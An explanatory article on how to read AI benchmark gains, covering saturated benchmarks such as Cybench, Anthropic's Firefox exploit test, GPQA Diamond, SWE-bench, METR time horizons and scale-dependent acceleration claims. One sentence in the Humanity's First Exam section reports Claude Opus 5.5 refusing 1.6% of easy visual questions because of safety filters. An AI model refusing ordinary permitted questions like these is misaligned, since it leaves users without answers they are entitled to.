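Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both score 100%, so the percentage-point difference between them is zero. The error ratio is zero divided by zero and the log-odds gain is infinity minus infinity, so both are undefined. Measured from Opus 4.5, the gain is 11 points, but the error ratio is 0 and the log-odds gain is infinite whether Mythos Preview is slightly or vastly better.

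An upper limit on the error rate is more useful, but it depends on whether we count attempts or challenges. For 350 attempts without a failure, the Wilson interval gives a limit of about 1.1%, which applies to further attempts at these same 35 challenges. For other challenges of the same kind, the limit is about 10%, because the sample is 35 challenges, however often Anthropic repeated them with Mythos Preview.

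Anthropic judged Cybench "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities" and didn't run it for the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The April card also mentions that testers had found successful solutions that the grader had marked as failures. Near a ceiling, a few such errors can make up most of a model's apparent failures.

The tie is compatible with almost any difference in ability above the level Cybench requires. It is fair to write that both models solved every challenge, as long as the reader also learns that there were only 35. The tie does not justify claiming that AI hacking ability has levelled off, and the same two models' results on CyberGym contradict that claim.

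CyberGym itself didn't last much longer. By September 2026, Anthropic had dropped it too, "due to saturation".

### Firefox: when a "small increase" removes most failures

The September card gives exact counts for one test. A model receives a collection of crashes in version 147 of the Firefox browser and has to turn one into a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw behind the crash to run the attacker's code. Each model had 250 attempts.

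| Model | Full exploits | Failures | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 131 | 119 | 52.4% | 0.10 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 221 | 29 | 88.4% | 2.03 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 245 | 5 | 98.0% | 3.89 |

Anthropic calls the step from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 "a small increase". In points, it is much smaller than the step from Opus 5 to Mythos 5 (9.6 versus 36). In log-odds, the two steps are nearly the same size, 1.86 for the later step and 1.94 for the earlier one. By error ratio, the later step is larger, because it removed 83% of the remaining failures and the earlier one removed 76%.

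However, the exact counts make the result look more certain than it is. When Anthropic introduced the test in April, it said the 250 attempts were five tries from each of 50 starting points. It also found that nearly every success by Mythos Preview relied on the same two bugs. Attempts that share a starting point or a bug tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than 250 independent attempts would. In the worst case, all five tries from a starting point would always have the same result, and the effective sample size would be 50. The 95% range for the error ratio would then be about 0.02 to 1.4, which includes 1, meaning no improvement.

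The scoring rule matters even more than the scale. The test gives half marks for a controlled crash, which is a step towards a full exploit. Opus 5 earned at least half marks in 87.2% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 90.0%, a gap of 2.8 percentage points, or 0.28 in log-odds. For full exploits, the gap is 36 percentage points, or 1.94 in log-odds. Someone who saw only the half-mark figures would conclude that the models were almost equal, and converting those figures to another scale would not correct the mistake.

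The sentence "In Anthropic's Firefox test, failures fell from 29 to 5 in 250 attempts" is accurate and needs no statistics. A headline that Mythos 5.1 can break into Firefox 98% of the time would be wrong, because the test leaves out the browser's process sandbox and other defences that a real attacker would have to get past.

### GPQA Diamond: two questions apart

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranks first on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard for GPQA Diamond, with 96.3%. The same model on a different effort setting is second with 96.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is third with 95.3%.

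Each of the 198 questions is worth about half a percentage point. GPT-6 Astra's best score equals about 190.7 correct answers, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's equals about 188.7. The two models therefore differ by about two questions, while GPT-6 Astra's two settings differ by less than half a question.

By error ratio, GPT-6 Astra, the leader, makes 21% fewer errors than Gemini 3.8 Flash (about 7.3 instead of 9.3). The 95% range for that ratio runs from 0.3 to 2.0, so the data are compatible with GPT-6 Astra making about a third as many errors or twice as many. Item-by-item results could not establish the lead either. In the case most favourable to GPT-6 Astra, the models disagree on only two questions and it wins both, but if the models were equally good, one of them would win both half the time.

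The index separates the two models much more clearly. Mantell and Stewart list GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 157, a gap of 12 points. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models used to set the scale, are 20 points apart. The gap shows up on the index because it includes harder benchmarks, on which the models' scores differ more.

Older models with equal benchmark scores can also differ on the index. In Epoch AI's data for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and GPT-4o mini both score 91%, but their index scores are 119.8 and 126.1.

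For GPQA Diamond, the safest conclusion is that the leading models are too close for the test to rank. The data don't support "GPT-6 Astra is the best model at science", because its lead is only two questions. They also don't support "Google's small model has caught up with OpenAI's best", because a lack of evidence for a gap isn't evidence that there is none, and the index suggests that the gap is large.

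### Coding: faults in the tasks and in the hardware

SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark that OpenAI abandoned, has more tasks with flawed tests than tasks the leading model fails. OpenAI's partial review found flawed tests in at least 82 of the 500 tasks, and the leading model, from Anthropic, scored 93.9%, which means it failed about 30.

Setting aside the 82 flawed tasks leaves 418. Even if the model passed all 418, it must also have passed about 52 of the flawed ones to reach 470. Its 30 failures could all be on flawed tasks or all on the other 418, so its error rate on the 418 is between 0% and about 7%, assuming the tasks OpenAI didn't review are all sound.

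Suppose a successor passes ten more tasks and scores 95.9%. The raw error ratio would be about 0.67, a one-third reduction in errors. If all ten tasks were flawed, the successor might be no better at repairing software. But if the older model had failed only ten sound tasks and the successor passed them all, it would have eliminated the older model's genuine errors. The overall scores would be the same in both cases.

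A reporter could write that the model "passes 93.9% of the benchmark's official tests, including dozens that OpenAI considers flawed". The figures don't support claims that it fails 6% of real repair jobs or that a successor scoring 95.9% makes a third fewer mistakes.

The machines that run a test can also distort its results. Anthropic has a coding task in which a model rewrites a program that trains a small language model, and the score is how many times faster the program runs. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a bug in this test. Runs had used different types of processor, so part of the measured speed-up depended on which type a run got. Anthropic repeated the test on one type of processor, with roughly 30 trials per model.

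| Model | Published speed-up | Speed-up after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.09× | 30.75× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77× | 50.67× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.42× | 60.81× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 69.61× |

In the published figures, Mythos Preview's program was 1.4 times as fast as Opus 4.6's. After the fix, it was almost twice as fast. The fault had hidden much of the gain, since the re-run raised Mythos Preview's score by 43% but Opus 4.6's by only 2%. Comparing one model's old figure with another's new figure would be even worse. Mythos 5's 69.61× is 64% above Mythos Preview's published score but only 14% above its corrected one.

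This test has no upper limit, but reporting the result as time saved creates a ceiling at 100%. Opus 4.6's speed-up of 30.75× cuts training to about 3.3% of the original time, a saving of 96.7%. Mythos Preview's speed-up of 60.81× saves 98.4%. The gain between the two models is only 1.6 percentage points, although training takes about half as long. Speed-up is the better measure here because anyone who runs the program many times will care how many runs fit into a day.

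### Humanity's First Exam: a stricter rule

Kelly and colleagues at Google kept the questions easy and made the scoring stricter, whereas most benchmarks are made harder by adding harder questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family contains one original question and three variants that change details, such as names or layout, but require the same skill. Every model answered every question six times.

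The ordinary score is the share of all these answers that are correct. The strict score for a family is the chance that, when four of the six answers to each question are drawn at random, all 16 drawn answers are correct. Kelly and colleagues average the strict score over the 136 families.

Suppose a model gives 23 correct answers out of 24 in one family, so one question has one wrong answer among its six. There are 15 ways to choose four of those six answers, and only five of them leave out the wrong one. The family's strict score is therefore 5/15, or one third, while its ordinary score is 23/24, or 95.8%.

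The strict score depends on how a model's errors are distributed across families. A model that made one error in every family would score 95.8% by the ordinary rule and 33% by the strict one. If the same number of errors fell in as few families as possible, the ordinary score would still be 95.8%, but the strict score would be about 96%. No formula applied to the ordinary score can distinguish these two models.

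Five of the 18 models' results show the effect:

| Model | Correct on one try | Correct every time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 85.8% under the strict rule, which requires a model to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points under the strict rule.

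Much of that widening comes from using percentage points. GPT-6.2 Astra had 25% as many errors as Claude Opus 5.5 under the ordinary rule and 21% as many failures under the strict rule, so the error ratio shows a large gap under both. In log-odds, the gap grows from 1.46 to 1.97.

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol better illustrate what the stricter rule adds. On one try, they are half a point apart, with an error ratio of 0.81 and a log-odds gap of 0.21. Under the stricter rule, they are 5.5 points apart, with an error ratio of 0.58 and a log-odds gap of 0.61.

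The difference comes from the kind of mistakes each model makes. GPT-6.2 Astra tends to fail the same few questions every time, so its score hardly changes when it needs only one success in four tries at each question (97.9%). GPT-6.2 Sol's errors vary more from one try to the next. It solves 98.4% of the questions at least once in four tries, more than Astra, but it is less likely to repeat a success. The 5.5-point gap is still uncertain, because the margins of error on the two strict scores are 4.3 and 5.2 points.

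The strict rule can change which model ranks higher. GPT-6.1 Sol scores half a point above Gemini 4 Carbon on one try but 1.4 points below it under the strict rule. Both gaps are well within the noise. Converting a single benchmark's scores to error ratios or log-odds cannot cause this kind of reversal, because those conversions preserve the ranking.

The formula for long chains of steps doesn't predict the strict scores either. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, 97.8% accuracy would give 16 correct answers in a row about 70% of the time. The actual figure is 92.4%, because most of its errors recur on the same questions. Testers have to run a model many times to learn how reliable it is over many attempts.

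Models with equal index scores can also score very differently on this exam. Mantell and Stewart put both Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 on the ECI, but their strict scores are 76.6% and 49.7%. About three quarters of the wrong answers across all 18 models were visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. A general index gives much less weight to that skill than this exam does.

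Some of the measured gap comes from refusals and technical failures rather than wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of runs because of safety filters, and a single refusal can ruin a whole family's score. Counting refusals and technical failures as correct would raise its strict score from 63.0% to 67.4%. The effort setting matters more. On low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's score drops by 2.9 points on one try but by 18.1 points under the strict rule.

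Kelly and colleagues also chose the questions to expose failures. At least one model from a test panel had to fail each question at least once, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail at everyday requests. Most of the 18 models were released after the questions were finished, which makes the comparison between them fairer.

A reporter could write, "The best models answer 96% to 98% of these easy questions correctly, but they get all 16 answers right in about 86% of groups of similar questions." It would be wrong to write that they fail 14% of easy questions, since one wrong answer fails the whole group.

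The results also don't show that people are more reliable. Four people answered the original question in each family without tools, each answering once rather than 16 times, and 90.8% of their answers were correct. That is lower than the best models' scores on one try, even though the researchers had removed questions that more than one of the four people got wrong.

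## Stating a gain as hours of human work or months of progress

A day's work is easier to picture than a log-odds gain of 0.88 or a 12-point lead on the ECI. This is the appeal of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time. Other analysts express a gain as months of ordinary progress. Both conversions depend on assumptions that readers can't see in the final number.

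### How METR measures a time horizon

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculated the horizons it published up to May 2026:

1. METR designed 228 software tasks, each with written instructions and a program that marks the result.
2. Software engineers attempted the tasks against the clock, typically about four attempts per task. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. (The geometric mean of 1 hour and 4 hours is 2 hours.) For 29% of the tasks it had no valid timings and used an expert's figure instead.
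3. Each AI model attempted the tasks repeatedly without human help. The calculation uses only success or failure and ignores how long the model took.
4. For each model, METR fitted a curve of success against the logarithm of task length, then read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic, unlike the exponential decay in Ord's half-life model:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

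Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in minutes, α reflects the model's overall strength, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the length doubles. At a 50% success rate the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is 2^(α ÷ β) minutes.

Suppose α is 4.74 and β is 0.6. The horizon is then 2^7.9, or about 240 minutes.

| Task length | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
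| 1 hour | 1.2 | 77% |
| 2 hours | 0.6 | 65% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 16 hours | −1.2 | 23% |

This model's 80% horizon is only about 48 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon.

### Difficulty measured with a stopwatch

METR's formula has the same form as the simplest IRT model, in which the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. An ordinary IRT analysis infers the difficulties from the models' answers, while METR takes them from the time people needed. If β is the same for every model, doubling the horizon adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every task. With β at 0.6, a tenfold increase in the horizon is a gain of 2 logits.

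Nguyen and Fithian checked this with an IRT model that estimated how hard each task was from human times and the results of 26 AI models. After rescaling, its estimates of the AI models' abilities almost exactly matched METR's time horizons (R² = 0.996), so a time horizon is an ability estimate in more familiar units.

However, the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon, about 4 minutes, was in the range where difficulty barely rises. Difficulty could also rise unevenly among tasks longer than a day, for which METR had almost no data.

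### Why the range for Opus 4.6 was so wide

METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes, or about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

The task suites had too few long tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used to estimate its original horizons took people 8 hours or less. Cotra counts only 19 tasks above that length in the later suite. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The lengths of long tasks were also more likely to be guesses.

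Nineteen tasks give only an imprecise estimate of a model's time horizon. If the model has a 50% chance on each task and tries each once, the information formula from item response theory gives a standard error of 0.46 logits for its ability. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, this error equals 0.76 doublings, and the 95% range for the horizon extends by a factor of nearly 3 in each direction. Shorter tasks would narrow this range somewhat, but guessed task lengths and uncertainty about the curve's slope would widen it.

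Running the same tasks again helps less than it would if the attempts were independent, because a model tends to get the same result each time. In METR's data, 83% of sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that independent attempts would have given about 60%.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is also lopsided, running from a little under half the estimate to more than five times the estimate. Failures on long tasks rule out a very long horizon, and Opus 4.6 had few of them. If a model solved every task in the suite, its interval would have no upper limit, for the same reason that a perfect score gives no finite estimate of ability.

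### METR's November 2026 update

In March, Cotra guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, and doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure them. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added more open-ended tasks, and tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite.

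*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models could finish, measured in human working time, was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year.

Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

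One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding successful attempts, which is easiest when a program can check the answer. A week-long horizon on tasks a program can check is therefore weak evidence about how well a model would do at a week of choosing research directions.

### Errors in the human times

Any error in the human times also affects the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to include the uncertainty in those times, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

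An error shared by all the horizons matters more. People differ a lot in how fast they work, and a systematic error as large as that spread would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. A horizon reported as 12 hours could then be about 5 hours or about 28.

METR's averages also leave out failed attempts. Suppose three engineers finish a task in 2 hours each and a fourth gives up after 6. The task's official length is 2 hours, although a typical engineer might need longer. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

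The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too short by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the number of doublings between two models stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would make the long tasks look too short compared with the others. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

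Claims about the rate of growth in horizons are therefore safer than claims about how many hours a particular model can handle.

### Months ahead of a trend

Analysts convert a gain into months by dividing it by the rate of progress. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew by a factor of 2.45, or 1.3 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is 4.7 months of progress.

The number of months depends heavily on which period sets the doubling time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts it at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. At 210 days per doubling, the same gain equals about nine months of progress. The uncertainty in the horizon matters even more. If Opus 4.5 stays at 293 minutes and the doubling time at 3.6 months, the gain ranges from two weeks to more than 13 months across the interval for Opus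 4.6.

A model's lead over a trend works in the same way:

months ahead = (model's score − score the trend predicts for that date) ÷ trend's slope per month

Suppose a model scores 160 when the trend predicts 153, and the trend rises by 1 point a month. The model is seven months ahead. An analyst who fits the line only to recent, faster-improving models gets a prediction of 155.5 and a slope of 1.5 points a month, so the lead is 4.5 ÷ 1.5, or three months. A steeper trend can shrink the lead in two ways, by predicting a higher score and by making each point worth less time.

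Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used this method to judge the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

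Some commentators had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal, partly because some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and partly because models were already scoring near the ceiling on benchmarks including Cybench and CyberGym. The gap became clear on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, where models still had room to improve.

Epoch AI also had to choose ceilings. It capped CyberGym at 95% because about 5% of the flaws are described too vaguely, and ExploitGym at 65% because the benchmark's makers estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow the required attack. Any ExploitGym ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results.

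The seven-month figure applies mainly to exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI had no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. In May 2026, reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 baseline, but more searching could explain much of the increase, because Anthropic's programme for securing software had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

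### How far behind are open-weight models?

Analysts also use months to describe how far open-weight (downloadable) models lag behind closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on a fit to METR's data. The doubling time converts this lag back into a ratio of task lengths. Closed models' horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, so 4.4 months is 0.8 doublings, which implies that closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. At the 3.6-month doubling time from METR's update, the same lag would imply tasks about 2.3 times as long.

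Mozilla also cites Epoch AI's figure of 8 ECI points, or about four months, for the average gap. That implies about 2 points a month. At that rate, the 5-point gap on 1 September equals two and a half months.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matches the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. An open model can therefore be close behind in general ability but much further behind in an ability that matters for safety policy.

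Finding the date when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score gives the lag in days without requiring a choice of slope. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an Artificial Analysis index that puts older and newer models on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

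Kimi's lag was 64 days when its developer released the weights on 4 November. It grew to 93 days only because 29 days passed without a better open model. The method also becomes less reliable near a ceiling. If closed models gained only a point or two over half a year, a one-point error in an open model's score could move the matching date by months.

Extrapolating a lag also assumes that its trend will continue. In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extrapolated the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis' main index to zero, which gave the date in the title. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, though on a different index. Dborin had doubted the forecast because the average lag across 18 measures had stayed almost flat at just under five months.

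Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, object to using any single set of benchmarks for the whole history, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era. The objection is fair for long trend lines, but if the benchmarks change, a change in open models' lag may come from the new benchmarks. A report should therefore give the lag on each set separately.

### What hours and months can't tell us

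Log-odds on one benchmark mean little unless the reader knows how hard its items are. Hours of human work tie the result to something outside the benchmark, and they can keep rising as long as testers can find harder tasks. This works if human time predicts AI success. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found a strong relationship between the two for a mix of software and reasoning tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR later found only a weak one for video understanding, so a horizon in hours would be much less informative there.

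Readers can also misinterpret this familiar unit. A 12-hour horizon means that the model completes half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. It doesn't measure how long the model can work, and a manager can't assume that the model will finish any given 12-hour task.

A horizon doesn't measure hours saved either. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that did measure savings, in which people used either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 to make a model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody could have calculated that figure from the two models' horizons.

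Horizons measured on one kind of work may not apply to another. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons estimated from ECI scores with those on internal work at OpenAI and Google. The ECI-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long. Converting ECI scores into hours may account for some of that gap, but differences between the tasks could also be large. Similarly, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

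When horizons reach several weeks, even the human baseline becomes unclear. Cotra observes that several people can rarely split a one-hour debugging job but can usually split a month-long project. A model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on much longer projects if other models divided up the work. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a project well takes a lot of time and requires understanding the whole project. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has suggested measuring difficulty by how many days a large team would need.

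A gain stated in months is easy to misread as a lead over competitors or as a forecast. "Seven months ahead" compares Mythos Preview with a trend line, and GPT-5.5 was already about three months ahead of that line, so OpenAI was not seven months behind. A three-month lag for open models is measured from when closed models publicly reached a score. Raschka notes that their developers may have reached it earlier in private, and the next open model may take more or less than three months to match today's best.

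## Checking whether a claimed acceleration depends on the scale

A claim that AI progress is speeding up compares two gains, so it needs a scale on which gains at different levels are comparable. Suppose three models come out six months apart and score 80%, 90% and 95% on the same benchmark.

| Scale | The three values | First gain | Second gain | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80%, 90%, 95% | 10 points | 5 points | Slows |
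| Error rate | 20%, 10%, 5% | Halved | Halved | Steady |
| Log-odds | 1.39, 2.20, 2.94 | 0.81 | 0.75 | Nearly steady |
| Steps finished half the time | 3.1, 6.6, 13.5 | 3.5 steps | 6.9 steps | Accelerates |

The last row assumes a chain of independent steps in which one failure ruins the task. Even there, the acceleration disappears if we count doublings instead of steps, since the length grows by a factor of about 2.1 each time.

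Assuming the wrong ceiling can also create or hide an apparent acceleration. If a faultless model could score only 97% on this benchmark, avoidable errors fall from 17% to 7% and then to 2%. These are cuts of 59% and 71%, so progress that looked steady now accelerates. The log-odds gains become 1.01 and 1.31.

Noise is a bigger problem here than it is for a single gain. The second gain minus the first equals the newest score, minus twice the middle score, plus the oldest. Any error in the middle score therefore counts double:

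standard error of the change in pace = √(s₁² + 4s₂² + s₃²)

The three s terms are the standard errors of the three scores. If each model answered a different set of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two gains is 0.27 in log-odds. The second gain was 0.06 smaller than the first, with a 95% range from 0.6 smaller to 0.5 larger. Using the same questions for all three models would narrow that range, but three scores near a ceiling are rarely enough to show that progress sped up or slowed down.

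### Claims that survive a change of scale

Some claims hold on every scale that keeps the models in the same order. One example is "The new model beat the record." Claims about when a model first reached a given score also hold, because changing the scale changes the score's value but not the date. The same is true of a lag in days between open and closed models. We can also compare a company that took twelve months to get from 80% to 90% with one that took six, since both covered the same stretch of the scale.

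A claim that progress accelerated always depends on the scale. With any three rising scores, we can choose an order-preserving scale that puts the middle score close to the first, which makes progress appear to accelerate, or close to the last, which makes it appear to slow down. Only changes to the scale's unit or zero point are sure to preserve the claim.

A sudden break in a trend depends less on the choice of scale than a gradual bend does. Converting a trend to a new scale multiplies its slope at each point by a factor that depends only on the score at that point. The score is the same just before and just after a break, so the factor is the same too. If the slope triples at the break on one scale, it triples there on every other scale that is smooth at that score. A conversion can produce a false break only if the scale has a kink at that score, for example where it switches from an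 easy test to a harder one.

A dozen models are too few to tell a sharp break from a quick bend by eye. Analysts also measure slopes over years rather than at a single point, and the ratio between two slopes measured this way changes with the scale.

### The 2023 argument about sudden abilities

Researchers have already had this dispute about model size rather than time. In 2022, several researchers reported that large language models had "emergent" abilities, which were absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the abruptness often came from the metric.

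Suppose three models of increasing size must each produce a five-digit answer, and they get each digit right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. Accuracy per digit rises by 20 points at each step. But if the grader gives credit only when all five digits are right, and the errors are independent, the scores are 3%, 17% and 59%, so the second gain is about three times the first.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that leaps in the GPT-3 family's arithmetic scores became smooth slopes when they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. They also deliberately produced apparent leaps in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

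Jason Wei, who led the 2022 work, objected in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that the harsh metric is often the one people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no use to them even though it is close. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave a different reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They found that on some tasks models stayed at chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level and then improved, even on smooth metrics.

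Neither reply changes the arithmetic. A leap on an all-or-nothing metric is real for someone who needs the whole answer, but it isn't evidence that anything abrupt happened inside the model. Some leaps remain on smooth metrics, so the 2023 paper doesn't explain every leap.

### Lewis's case against every current scale

Lewis argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability as a whole is an interval scale, so nobody can show that progress is exponential or that it has stalled.

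The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets the intervals between its scores from the link function it assumes, and other curves fit the data about as well. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem by itself, because a different curve would mostly change the fine detail. Replacing each model's ECI score with its rank gives similar results, with a correlation of about 0.97.

Rank is an obviously bad scale, however, and his reason for rejecting it leads to his main objection. On this scale, the apparent pace of improvement depends on a company's release schedule. One large upgrade released after six months raises the top rank by one, while the same improvement released in 100 small instalments raises it by 100.

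Lewis thinks that benchmarks have a similar effect on the ECI. Their makers design them to separate current models and those expected soon, so the benchmarks change as the models do. Progress could be stalling while new benchmarks spread the models out over ever narrower ranges of ability, and the two effects could cancel to produce a straight line. The index can separate the two effects only by assuming that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from its position and steepness. Mokken scaling drops that assumption but gives only the order of the models.

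An apparent acceleration in time horizons can also depend on the scale, even though they look more solid because hours have a true zero. Lewis points out that the logarithm of a model's horizon is almost a straight-line function of its raw score on METR's tasks, with each extra 6 percentage points or so doubling the horizon. The same results can therefore appear as a fairly straight line in scores or as a curve in hours that rises faster and faster.

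He also suggests that the horizon in hours grows so fast because the time people need may grow exponentially with difficulty. A question that takes a mathematics PhD student an hour might take someone else weeks with the textbooks, yet few of us would call the student hundreds of times better at maths. If so, equal steps in ability multiply the horizon by equal factors, and its logarithm is the more natural scale.

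Treating equal gains in hours as equal progress has strange results. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 719 minutes, 426 more than Opus 4.5's 293, so one version update would be a larger advance than all the AI progress before it. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but any exponential trend has this property. If the horizon doubles every six months, the gain over the last seven months is always larger than all earlier gains combined.

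Lewis thinks some scales are better than others. People can often rank large gaps by size even when they can't measure them, so capability is probably closer to linear in the ECI than in some absurd transformation of it. But he claims that this is too weak a basis for statements about curvature.

### The same problem in schools

Lewis compares the ECI with vertical scaling, which links tests for different school years so that one scale covers them all. For example, eight-year-olds and eleven-year-olds take different tests, and examiners link the two through shared questions or shared pupils. Lewis calls the practice "nightmarish" because the choice of method can make pupils' progress seem to slow down or speed up as they get older.

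Education research shows that a trend in test scores can depend on the scale. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, Bond and Lang (2013) studied how the gap in reading scores between Black and white American children changes in the first years of school. They assigned new values to the scores while keeping the children in the same order. Plausible choices of values turned a growing gap into a shrinking one in one national survey and greatly reduced the gap's growth in another.

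Some findings depend less on the scale. In *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations*, Briggs and Weeks (2009) built eight vertical scales from the same Colorado reading tests. The amount of growth depended on the scale, but pupils' progress slowed with age on all eight. Those scales came from reasonable choices within one family of methods, and an analyst could have deliberately built a ninth that reversed the result. The agreement among the eight is still useful evidence, because the ninth would need a separate justification.

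AI researchers have less data than school testers do. A school test may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models in the ECI, and most models have results on only a minority of the benchmarks. But AI models don't get tired, and testers can rerun them as often as they like, so he thinks measurement of AI could eventually be better than measurement of people.

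### Epoch AI's evidence for a faster pace since 2024

Epoch AI defends the scale that Lewis criticizes. It says that the slope of an ECI trend means nothing in isolation, but that a change in the slope indicates faster or slower progress. It adds that other things we care about need not rise in step with the index. When the ECI launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

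According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at the faster rate and every 10 months at the slower one.

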